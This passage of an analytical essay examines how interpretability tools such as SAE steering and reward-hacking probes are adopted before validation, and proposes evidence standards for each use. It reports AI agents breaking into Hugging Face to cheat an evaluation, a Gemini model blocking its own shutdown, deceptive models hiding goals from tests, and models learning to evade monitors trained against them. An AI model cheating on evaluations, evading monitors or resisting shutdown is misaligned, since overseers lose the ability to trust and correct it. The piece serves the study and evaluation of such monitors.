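Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, began offering this in 2024. Its post *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, published that November, recommended steering with SAE latents when prompting falls short, and claimed that modifying one "is as easy as testing a new prompt". It argued that prompts often force a binary choice, whereas a latent can be set to any strength. The evidence was a chart of how the average length of a model's answers changed as Goodfire turned up a latent for conciseness. The post didn't include an obvious baseline, such as asking the model for 50, 100 or 200 words.

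In December, Goodfire launched Ember, a service for steering two Llama models, and named Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs among its early users. One feature, Auto Steer, chose which latents to adjust, and how strongly, from a short description of the desired behaviour. Goodfire also suggested using Ember to resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and to build classifiers. Its example classifier used three latents to judge the sentiment of financial text and was right 75% of the time. Goodfire wrote in the announcement that such classifiers "may" be faster and cheaper than the alternatives.

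*AxBench* appeared a month later and found that prompting controlled models much better than SAE steering did. Outsiders have since tested Goodfire's product, Auto Steer. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compared it with prompting on 14 steering requests and found that steering substantially reduced the model's performance even when it produced the desired behaviour. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, which also evaluates Auto Steer, treats outperforming prompting as something a future steering method might achieve.

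Goodfire had a financial reason to promote steering and promoted it before these tests existed. That doesn't prove the money affected its judgement. Researchers with nothing to sell, such as Kantamneni and colleagues, had also expected more from SAEs than they found. An engineer with no stake in the company could have believed in 2024 that steering would beat prompting.

Stronger evidence would be an unfavourable test that the company had withheld, or a case where it read the same data more favourably than outsiders did. The closest public example concerns side effects. Goodfire said that steering could make a model more resistant to jailbreaks "without affecting performance, latency or cost", while the later test of Auto Steer found a large loss of performance. But both results may be right, because the jailbreak defence steered the model only when it detected a jailbreak and so could have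 left ordinary requests unaffected.

Goodfire's investors don't seem to have been paying for its SAE product in particular. In April 2025, a month after Google DeepMind published its negative results on SAEs, Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* named Anthropic among the company's new investors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The company retired its SAE demonstration and programming interface the same month, and gave no reason in the notice on its old post. The valuation may have reflected the company's staff, its research or its newer products, which use interpretability to train and monitor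 models.

Commercial work can produce checkable evidence too. In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that releases the data and code behind its models, described how the company Goodfire had used them to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to test fixes. Since the materials are public, other researchers can try to repeat the work.

### Goodfire, OpenAI and Anthropic

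In November 2026, the technology news site The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Another of the site's articles, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, described talks about "a possible acquisition or partnership" and reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research on neurons. If that research helped to attract an offer, a lot of money depended on a working hypothesis that other researchers had barely begun to test. But OpenAI could also have wanted Goodfire's staff or its monitoring tools.

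On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would work inside the company and independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. An assessor that hopes to be bought by the company it is assessing has a reason not to embarrass it. OpenAI's rules for the assessments cover disclosure of conflicts, cooling-off periods and publication, which suggests that it anticipated the problem. It will be easier to judge whether the arrangement affects any findings when the assessors publish some.

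Anthropic has been open about its commercial interest in interpretability. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations highly. In the next sentence, he told competitors who dislike this idea to invest more in interpretability themselves, so the remark was at least partly meant to goad them.

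The essay's technical claims are more cautious than that motive might suggest. Amodei conceded that there was "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value". Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027, but Amodei himself bet that a reliable "MRI for AI" would arrive within five to ten years, which means 2030 at the earliest. Ambitious goals attract money and staff, and readers may remember the 2027 goal as a forecast.

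### Legal demands for explanations

A company might also use an untested method because the law requires an explanation and the method can supply one, but the evidence for this is thin. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, only three of the 34 respondents (8.8%) named compliance with regulations as a goal, while 20 wanted to increase trust and 18 wanted to debug or improve a model. Only six respondents worked in industry, so we can infer little from the low figure about banks or insurers, where compliance is more likely to matter.

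Amodei cites mortgage lending as an example of a business where the law requires decisions to be explainable, and says this stops lenders from using opaque models at all. That would also delay the use of untested explanations. Such a requirement would encourage early use only if lenders could satisfy it with any plausible explanation. The authorities could instead insist on explanations that someone can check, such as counterfactual ones.

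In his essay, Amodei argued against requiring interpretability tests for the most advanced models, because it wasn't clear what a law should ask companies to do. He preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. Amodei doesn't discuss a possible side effect of this rule, which is that a company that lists an interpretability test would look more careful than one that doesn't, even if nobody has shown that the test works. Asking companies to disclose the evidence for each test would reduce that advantage.

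### Fear of deceptive models

The safety motive comes from the worry that a deceptive model will behave well whenever it suspects a test. Amodei compares questioning such a model to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may tell you something but is obviously unreliable. Orgad and colleagues go further and say that nobody can fully establish a model's aims without interpretability. If they are right, a detector that reads activations is necessary.

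But needing a lie detector doesn't make the available ones any good, and they are hard to test for the same reason they are wanted, which is that a model may hide its goals. If it never reveals them, researchers can't easily count the lies that a detector misses. Demand is therefore likely to be strongest for the uses that are hardest to validate.

Events in 2026 are fairly good evidence that fear raises demand. The Information reported that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while staff tried to work out how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. Lindsey cited similar incidents when explaining why Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), published in September, opens with one such incident from July, in which hundreds of OpenAI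 agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. The post then presents probes that detect reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the developers intended.

It is less clear that fear has lowered anyone's standards. Goodfire's 2024 post on steering did not measure steering against prompting. In 2026 Goodfire came much closer to the kind of test a buyer needs. It reported that its probes caught cheating that language models missed when reading the agents' written reasoning, and that the probes worked well beyond their training data.

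Some of the post's other claims deserve more caution. Goodfire found the signal by comparing average activations on simple, artificial code examples. It thinks the signal represents cheating partly because the signal responds strongly to passages such as one about computers designed to do well on speed tests, but these strongest examples may not be typical. Goodfire also reported reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks. Its description of reward hacking includes recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution. Copying is clearly a shortcut, but a model can notice that it is being tested and still do the work honestly. A broad definition makes both the problem and the need for the product look larger.

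Concern about safety can also make people more careful, because a false alarm now can make a serious warning harder to believe later. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that he wanted DeepMind's safety team to tell decision-makers when an alarming demonstration wasn't really alarming, so that they would believe the team when something was. Nanda had investigated the case in which Gemini blocked its own shutdown, because he thought the danger might be real. His manager had expected the case to be boring, and Nanda told Wiblin that the manager was right.

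### Researchers who changed course

Several researchers have published evidence against methods they had invested in, which suggests that these incentives do not control what researchers conclude. DeepMind's interpretability team reported its own disappointing results with SAEs and made SAEs a lower priority. Anthropic published a study in which its lie detectors failed on unfamiliar kinds of lie.

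Nanda was blunter in the interview. In Wiblin's summary, Nanda now thinks that the most ambitious vision of the field, which he once shared, is probably dead, and that SAEs, its biggest bet, have not met expectations. He also thinks that this kind of interpretability is probably too popular compared with other AI safety research. The leader of a team in the field has little to gain from saying so, except perhaps a valuable reputation for candour.

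Cammarata has also reversed a long-held view, writing that people misread the evidence that had convinced "much of the field, including me" that networks mix unrelated concepts. This undercuts the main reason for training SAEs, which Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, had sold access to. But the reversal went only partly against Goodfire's interests. The company had already retired that service, and because it sells interpretability, it stands to benefit from the essay's conclusion that the outlook for interpretability may be far better than people thought.

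Corrections often get less attention than the claims they correct. Wiblin described a pattern in which exciting interpretability results become widely known and later research shows them to be wrong or weaker than they seemed. Nanda's example was ROME. After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a model given the prompt "I love the Eiffel Tower. What city was Barack Obama born in?" may answer "Rome". Nanda attributes this to the edit inserting Rome so forcefully that it drowns out other facts. He still considers the original paper good work, but he complains that people too easily settle on one of several explanations for a result. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT*, for instance, kept using causal tracing despite the test by Hase and colleagues.

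The published reversals are also a biased sample, because they leave out an unknown number of negative results that people didn't publish. DeepMind wasn't selling SAEs, so publishing negative results about them harmed it less than it would have harmed a start-up whose only product relied on them.

The timing of the tests is another reason to doubt that commercial interest and concern about safety are the main causes of early use. LIME appeared in 2016, when far less money was at stake and few people worried about deceptive AI, and the first debugging study that included a simple alternative came six years later. The equivalent wait was about two years for deception probes and less than a year for SAEs, although both pressures had grown enormously. Three cases can't settle the matter, and a larger field will test everything sooner. But if those pressures kept people from running simple comparisons,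 the wait should have become longer. People may test a tool sooner when they are about to depend on it.

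## What evidence each use should require

Testing a tool early helps only if the test measures what its users will depend on. In 2026, four papers proposed standards for interpretability research. None specifies how much evidence a particular use requires, but together they contain most of the tests that would have revealed the failures of attribution maps, lie-detection probes, SAEs and model edits.

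### Four proposed standards

Orgad and colleagues end their paper with a six-point checklist. Researchers should choose a specific problem, decide who will use the findings, propose a concrete action, try it themselves where possible, and work with large models and realistic data. The last point is how to measure success. The result should beat standard methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, hold up in other settings, leave unrelated abilities intact, and give the intended audience something it can use. Orgad and colleagues object to "grading on a curve", meaning comparing interpretability methods only with each other.

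Moshkovitz and colleagues set five requirements for a paper. It should define precisely what it is trying to explain, make a main claim that an experiment could refute, test whether its explanations are faithful to the model, name a concrete use, and test the method with people in the setting it is meant for. They list common ways to fail, such as treating a picture as proof or claiming vaguely that a method "helps trust". Earlier papers have met each requirement separately, though perhaps none has met all five.

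*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case in which two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory accounts of how a network produced the same behaviour, and a third paper later found that each was partly right. It proposes a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms that don't fit into papers, and where the recurring lessons would be turned into guidelines for auditors. Its draft guidelines include running a method on random models, trying it where the mechanism is already known, and reporting failures.

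To show how an audit might work, they describe an invented study of a model that labels short patient descriptions as urgent or not urgent. The study claims to have found the components that recognise the signs of a heart attack. Its researchers replaced the symptoms in a description, restored one component's activations at a time, and recorded how much the probability of "urgent" rose. The auditors get the same results but object that the researchers measured only that probability. Suppose restoring a component raises "urgent" from 0.30 to 0.40 and "not urgent" from 0.30 to 0.45, while other words become less likely. The component looks important by the study's measure, but restoring it has pushed the model slightly towards the wrong answer. The auditors compare the two labels directly, find that several components no longer look important, and reject the claim.

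This audit checks a claim about the model. Lan and colleagues suggest that developers could retrain or remove only the relevant components when medical guidelines change. A hospital would also need to know how that compares with retraining the whole model and what else the change would affect, but the audit covers neither.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models. Two models can get the same benchmark score when one reasons soundly and the other relies on shortcuts, and trustworthy evidence about their internals would distinguish them. For this, claims about a model's internals would have to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In one of their examples, a translation model has a neuron that makes it choose the masculine form for "the doctor" in Spanish. If every doctor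 in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or "male", which would not. Finding out which requires testing the model on cases unlike the training data, such as female doctors or men with other jobs.

Lee and colleagues grade four kinds of method on whether their claims are falsifiable, predictive and reproducible, and none meets all three standards. SAEs and probes both get a "maybe" on the first two, but SAEs fail on reproducibility while probes pass. These grades are judgements rather than measurements. The pass for probes looks generous, because Lee and colleagues expect a reproducible interpretation to hold up on unfamiliar inputs, and lie-detection probes have often failed on unfamiliar kinds of lie.

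All four papers recommend that researchers test their claims by experiment instead of relying on appealing examples. This agreement counts for less than it would from four independent papers, because Fazl Barez is an author of three of them. The fourth, by Moshkovitz and colleagues, shares no authors with the others.

Asking people whether an explanation seems good is different from measuring whether they do a job better with it, and this difference explains most of the papers' apparent conflict over the role of people. Lan and colleagues list subjective human scoring as a warning sign when it is the main test. Moshkovitz and colleagues also distrust explanations that merely seem plausible. They regard trials with real users as perhaps the strongest evidence there is, but they want those trials to measure performance. The papers still disagree about how practical human evaluation is. Lan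 and colleagues prefer automated tests because human evaluation is inconsistent and hard to scale up.

The papers disagree more deeply about whether an explanation has to be right if acting on it works. Orgad and colleagues put the result first, whereas Lee and colleagues need the explanation to be right because they want to use it to judge the model. Lan and colleagues reply to people who care only about results that someone still has to define "working" and check that the tests resemble real use. That is true, but a company can do both without knowing why its detector works. Even Moshkovitz and colleagues allow that faithfulness may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. The right standard therefore depends on the use.

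### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measures

Interpretability researchers have a shared benchmark for some of their methods, the two-part Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*.

One part tests methods for finding the circuit behind a behaviour. In one task, a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A method ranks the connections inside the model by importance. The researchers keep the top-ranked ones and replace everything else with what the model computes on a different sentence, one with another right answer. If the model still prefers "Mary", the circuit accounts for the preference. They calculate

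*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing))

where *m* is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the other sentence's answer, and "nothing" means that they replaced every component. If *m* is 4 for the full model, −4 for nothing and 2 for the circuit, *f* is 6/8, or 0.75. They repeat this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measure how far *f* stays from 1 on average. A perfect method would score 0.

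Random rankings scored 0.75 on GPT-2, where lower is better, and several methods scored 0.03 or less. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to do the same task with a known circuit, so that they could check the rankings against the right answer. The best method on this test had an AUROC of 0.81. A method that measures the effect of each connection separately had the best score on GPT-2, 0.02, but its AUROC on the known circuit was 0.28, worse than guessing. The researchers suspect that they ran it on too few examples because it takes so long. Even so, the result shows why a good score on one measure can't replace a test with a known answer.

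The other part tests whether a method can find a particular concept in the activations. Suppose the concept is whether to carry a one in an addition. The researchers run the model on 17 + 25, but replace the activations that the method identified as representing the carry with those from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the method has found the right activations, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. No method did well on this task, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not represent the carry at all. A low score can therefore mean either that the method failed or that the model doesn't represent the concept.

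The methods differed more clearly on other tasks. One task was to find where Gemma 2 represents the position of the right answer when it answers easy science questions. A method trained on labelled examples of the concept scored 76% on average, compared with 63% for choosing among ordinary neurons and 54% for choosing among SAE latents. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a later contest improved on the original methods, for example by combining several ways of ranking connections. Moshkovitz and colleagues say explainability lacks this kind of measurable progress.

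Mueller and colleagues designed the benchmark to establish which methods are best "in general, regardless of downstream application", not to show whether any of them is useful. It doesn't test whether the methods help anyone fix a model or make a decision, and it doesn't compare them with prompting or with reading the output. The largest model it includes has 8 billion weights. The part about concepts leaves out every question that the model answered wrongly, although wrong answers are usually what an engineer wants to diagnose. A hospital could use the benchmark to rule out a method that does no better than chance, but it would still have to test the others on its own scans.

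### Requirements for each use

Orgad and colleagues come closest to matching the evidence to the use, with separate criteria for changing a model and for helping people act on its output. The table goes further, with requirements for each of the four uses. The requirements become stricter from left to right because someone checks a hypothesis before acting on it, while a change to a model affects everyone who uses it afterwards.

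| Test | Suggesting a hypothesis | Diagnosing an output | Detecting in operation | Changing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that could fail | What would show that a lead is wrong | What an experiment should show | What counts as a case, and the expected error rates | What should change and what should not |
| Randomisation control | Optional | Required | Required | Same change made elsewhere in the model |
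| Planted mechanism | Optional | Required | Required | Required |
| Cheap baseline | Guesses made without the tool | A direct experiment | Keyword search, or a model reading the text | Prompting or retraining |
| Shifted data | Optional | Unfamiliar cases | Unfamiliar cases and attempts at evasion | Reworded and indirect questions |
| Error rates | Share of leads that prove right | Share of diagnoses that prove right | False alarms and misses at the chosen cut-off | Share of changes that fail |
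| Side effects | Not needed | Not needed | Effects of acting on alarms | Other abilities, and repeated changes |
| Blinded trial with users | Not needed | Required | Required if people review alarms | Required if people choose the change |
| Retest when the model changes | Not needed | Required | Required, and at regular intervals | Required |

The stakes also vary within a column. A detector that only queues cases for someone to read needs less evidence than one that shuts down a service.

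Researchers should state in advance what result would count against a claim. The claim "this layer stores the fact" is hard to refute if every successful edit counts in its favour. It is easier to test whether edits work better in layers with stronger traces, and that claim failed when Hase and colleagues tested it.

A randomisation control removes what the method is supposed to find and checks that the output changes. Guided backpropagation failed this control because its maps stayed almost the same when the network's weights were scrambled. Narrower controls can reveal more problems. Clark and colleagues trained networks on photos in which the watermark gave no clue to the animal, and the maps still highlighted the watermark. An edit can be tested by making the same change in another part of the model, since that may work just as well.

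A control of this kind can't show what a method misses, so researchers also need to plant faults and check whether the method finds them. Adebayo and colleagues did this and found that attribution maps reveal almost nothing about wrong labels in the training data. Researchers need to plant more than one fault, and in different ways, because the way they plant a fault affects how easily a tool can find it.

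The strongest evidence against SAEs came from comparisons with simple baselines, in which they did worse than simple probes at detection and worse than prompting at control. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared several kinds of monitor on nine tasks and found that on six of them, probes and classifiers that only count distinctive words did better than monitors built from language models. A developer who shows that a probe beats a language model should therefore check that the probe also beats a word-count classifier.

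Tests on shifted data would have revealed that the linear probe for Gemini missed nearly every attack in a long prompt, and that other probes misjudged statements once someone added "not". *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes one way to build such a test for reward hacking. The researchers fine-tuned small models on datasets in which 0, 5, 10, 50, 90 or 100% of the examples showed reward hacking. They trained their monitor only on the 0% and 100% models, so the models in between were new to it.

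Error rates need to be measured at the cut-off that people will use. One lie-detection probe with an AUROC of 0.94 caught none of 139 lies at its usual cut-off.

Tests for side effects would have shown that a model edited to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome may also give Rome as Barack Obama's birthplace. Detectors can also have side effects if people use their alarms to train the model. Penalising the cheating a monitor catches can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't catch (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*).

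In a blinded trial, some people do a job with the tool and others do it without, and no participant knows which models are faulty. Such a trial would have revealed the tools' shortcomings in the income study, where most data scientists missed planted problems even though accurate plots made them visible. It would also have added a group without maps to the first study of attribution maps for debugging, in which everyone had one. These trials are expensive, and only four of the 34 people surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues had tested their explanations on users. Moshkovitz and colleagues would accept an automatic score in place of later trials once researchers have shown that it predicts how well people do the job.

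Most of the evidence for retesting comes from training. *hacktrace* (2026), which describes a monitor for cheating on programming tasks, points out that training a model against a monitor changes the behaviour the monitor has to detect. Hu and colleagues also warn that a monitor that works early in training may miss cheating later, which a test from the start of training would not reveal.

### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

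The probes that Goodfire described in September 2026 are a real tool to which these requirements can be applied. Goodfire compared average activations to find a direction that seemed to represent cheating, then built the probes to detect it. The passages that activated the direction most strongly included the one about speed tests and one about an AI system that converted aerial photographs into maps and back. That system cheated by hiding the information it would need later in a nearly invisible signal. Goodfire's figure of 50 to 96% for reward hacking comes from three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max.

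Goodfire suggests several uses for the probes that belong in different columns of the table. Developers could use the probes' alarms as a source of hypotheses about which tasks are broken or impossible and so encourage cheating. They could pause a run while a model is cheating, which is detection. They could also try to stop models from learning to cheat, which means changing the model.

The middle column below covers only the summary at the top of Goodfire's post. A full paper accompanies the post, so Goodfire may have run tests that the summary doesn't mention.

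| Test | What the summary reports | What a buyer should look for in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that could fail | Probes catch cheating that language models miss when reading the reasoning | Separate results for copying an answer and for merely noticing a test |
| Randomisation control | Nothing | The same procedure with shuffled labels |
| Planted mechanism | Nothing | Tasks with a known loophole, and the same tasks without it |
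| Cheap baseline | Language models that read the reasoning | The size of the advantage, and a comparison with word counts |
| Shifted data | Probes work well beyond their training data | Which data, and how much worse the results were |
| Error rates | No rates | False alarms and misses at a stated cut-off |
| Side effects | Ways of reducing cheating are still under study | The effect of pauses on honest runs |
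| Blinded trial with users | Nothing | Whether engineers find more broken tasks with the probes |
| Retest when the model changes | Nothing | Results after further training, especially against the probes |

Goodfire's broad definition of reward hacking affects all the other lines. If the probes respond when a model just recognises an evaluation, they could score well under that definition and still be poor at distinguishing models that cheat from models that recognise the test but don't cheat.

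The passages that activate a direction most strongly help people guess what it means, but they don't confirm the guess by themselves, because any direction has some strongest passages and people are good at finding a theme in them. As a control, Goodfire could also show the strongest passages for several random directions and ask people who don't know which is which to pick out the cheating direction.

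*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) offers a suitable design for the planted mechanism. The researchers trained some models on tasks with a known loophole and others on the same tasks without it. They knew exactly when a model had used the loophole, so they could check how accurately probes and language-model judges detected it. They trained their main probes on data outside those tasks. Their instructions to the judges didn't mention the loophole, but they calibrated the judges with some data from the tasks, which may have given the judges an advantage.

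Language models are a reasonable and demanding baseline for Goodfire's probes. The *malt dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of AI agents at work, from 21 models and 403 tasks. Language models given simple instructions detected reward hacking in these transcripts with an AUROC of up to 0.96. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 80 to 90% of bad runs when they could also read the agent's reasoning. Goodfire calls this approach slow and prohibitively expensive. That may be true if a language model reads everything, but Google's tests on Gemini suggest that it can be affordable when a cheap probe handles the clear cases.

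Probes may also add little when the cheating is easy to see. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* studied cheating that anyone could confirm from a model's output. The models mostly learned obvious tricks and rarely produced the hidden ones, for which a probe would be most useful. Goodfire's claim that its probes catch what language models miss is therefore the one that matters most to a buyer. To support it, Goodfire would need to report how many extra cases the probes caught, how a person confirmed that those cases were cheating, and how many false alarms the probes raised.

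A monitor that catches 80% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones is correct in 94% of its alarms when half of all runs involve cheating, but in only 14% when one run in a hundred does. This difference may soon matter. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) discusses a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat. An alarm threshold chosen using models that cheat most of the time could produce mostly false alarms on these newer models.

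Goodfire employees wrote the post. The company sells interpretability tools, and the page invites readers to request a demonstration. The three models are open, so researchers with no stake in the result can repeat the work. One successful repetition by outsiders would give a buyer better evidence than further tests by Goodfire.

Given the evidence in the summary, a developer could reasonably use the probes now to find broken tasks, because an engineer can check each lead by opening the task, and a false one wastes only a few minutes. Letting the probes stop runs automatically would require the missing error rates. Training a model against the probes would require much more evidence, since the training itself could make them useless.

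### Letting a tool suggest before it decides

A company can start using a tool before it finishes all nine tests. It can use the tool for suggestions from the first day and give its output more authority as evidence comes in. This matters to a company that wants to release a model next month and may object that the tests take too long when incidents are already happening.

A company with a probe for cheating could first run it on finished training runs and have engineers inspect the tasks with the most alarms. The engineers would write down each lead before checking it, so that leads that turn out to be wrong are counted too. Next, the company could run the probe on live runs without acting on its alarms, and record what it would have stopped. The engineers would also check a random sample of the runs it didn't flag, because alarms don't show what the probe missed. If the error rates were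 acceptable, an alarm could pause a run until a person had looked at it. The company would consider letting the probe stop runs or influence training without anyone checking only after all of these steps.

The accuracy the probe needs for that last step depends on what the company does with the alarms. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* describes a way to find out. The researchers randomly flipped some perfect labels to imitate monitors that are right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time, then used the resulting labels in training. A company could do the same on a small model before trusting a real monitor. The result would probably be too optimistic, because a real monitor's mistakes aren't random, and a model can learn to cheat in ways the monitor always misses.

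Staging mostly requires people's time. If a detector's false-positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* honest runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, engineers would have to check about 300 honest runs without finding a false alarm. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours. A detector of rare events may need a rate below 0.01%. To show that, they would have to check 30,000 runs, which would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

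Staging also means that while the probe runs silently, it may correctly identify a dangerous run that nobody stops. The company can reduce this risk by acting on some alarms early. An alarm from a poorly tested probe can be a good enough reason to pause a run, if pausing causes little disruption and is easy to undo. Until somebody has measured how many dangerous runs the probe misses, the absence of an alarm shouldn't be a reason to skip any other check.

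If a company replaces its model every few months and the tests take just as long, the tool may never get past the early stages. Some of the work carries over, such as the planted loopholes and the procedure for a user trial, but the company has to measure the error rates again for each new model. People may also promote the tool without meaning to. Engineers who have seen twenty good leads may stop checking them, and they are then using the tool to make decisions with only the evidence required for suggestions.

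It isn't clear who could enforce any of this. Lan and colleagues admit that they haven't worked out how to make people follow guidelines without holding back new ideas, or how to check claims about the largest models, where exhaustive tests would take too much computation. Conferences could at least require authors to report certain facts, such as a false-positive rate and a comparison with prompting. Biologists already have a reporting standard of this kind, MIAME, for experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once. It doesn't prescribe methods or results. Reviewers can quickly check whether a paper reports the required facts, even if judging them takes longer.

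Companies that buy a tool can ask the seller for error rates on their own data before paying. A developer that builds tools for itself has no such customer. Its release team could refuse to count a test as evidence until the tool has reached the right stage, but the same company also wants to release the model. Outside assessors would help if they were independent. Goodfire is one of the organisations assessing OpenAI's models, and an assessor that also sells monitoring tools shouldn't decide whether such tools are good enough.

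Regulators could enforce requirements for some uses, though current rules say little about evidence. According to Lan and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, but official guidance acknowledges that the law isn't clear about how much transparency this means. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was more specific in 2023, when it said that a lender that turns someone down because of their spending has to say which behaviour led to the decision. The lender's explanation is a diagnosis, and an examiner could test it by removing the behaviour from the application and rerunning the model.
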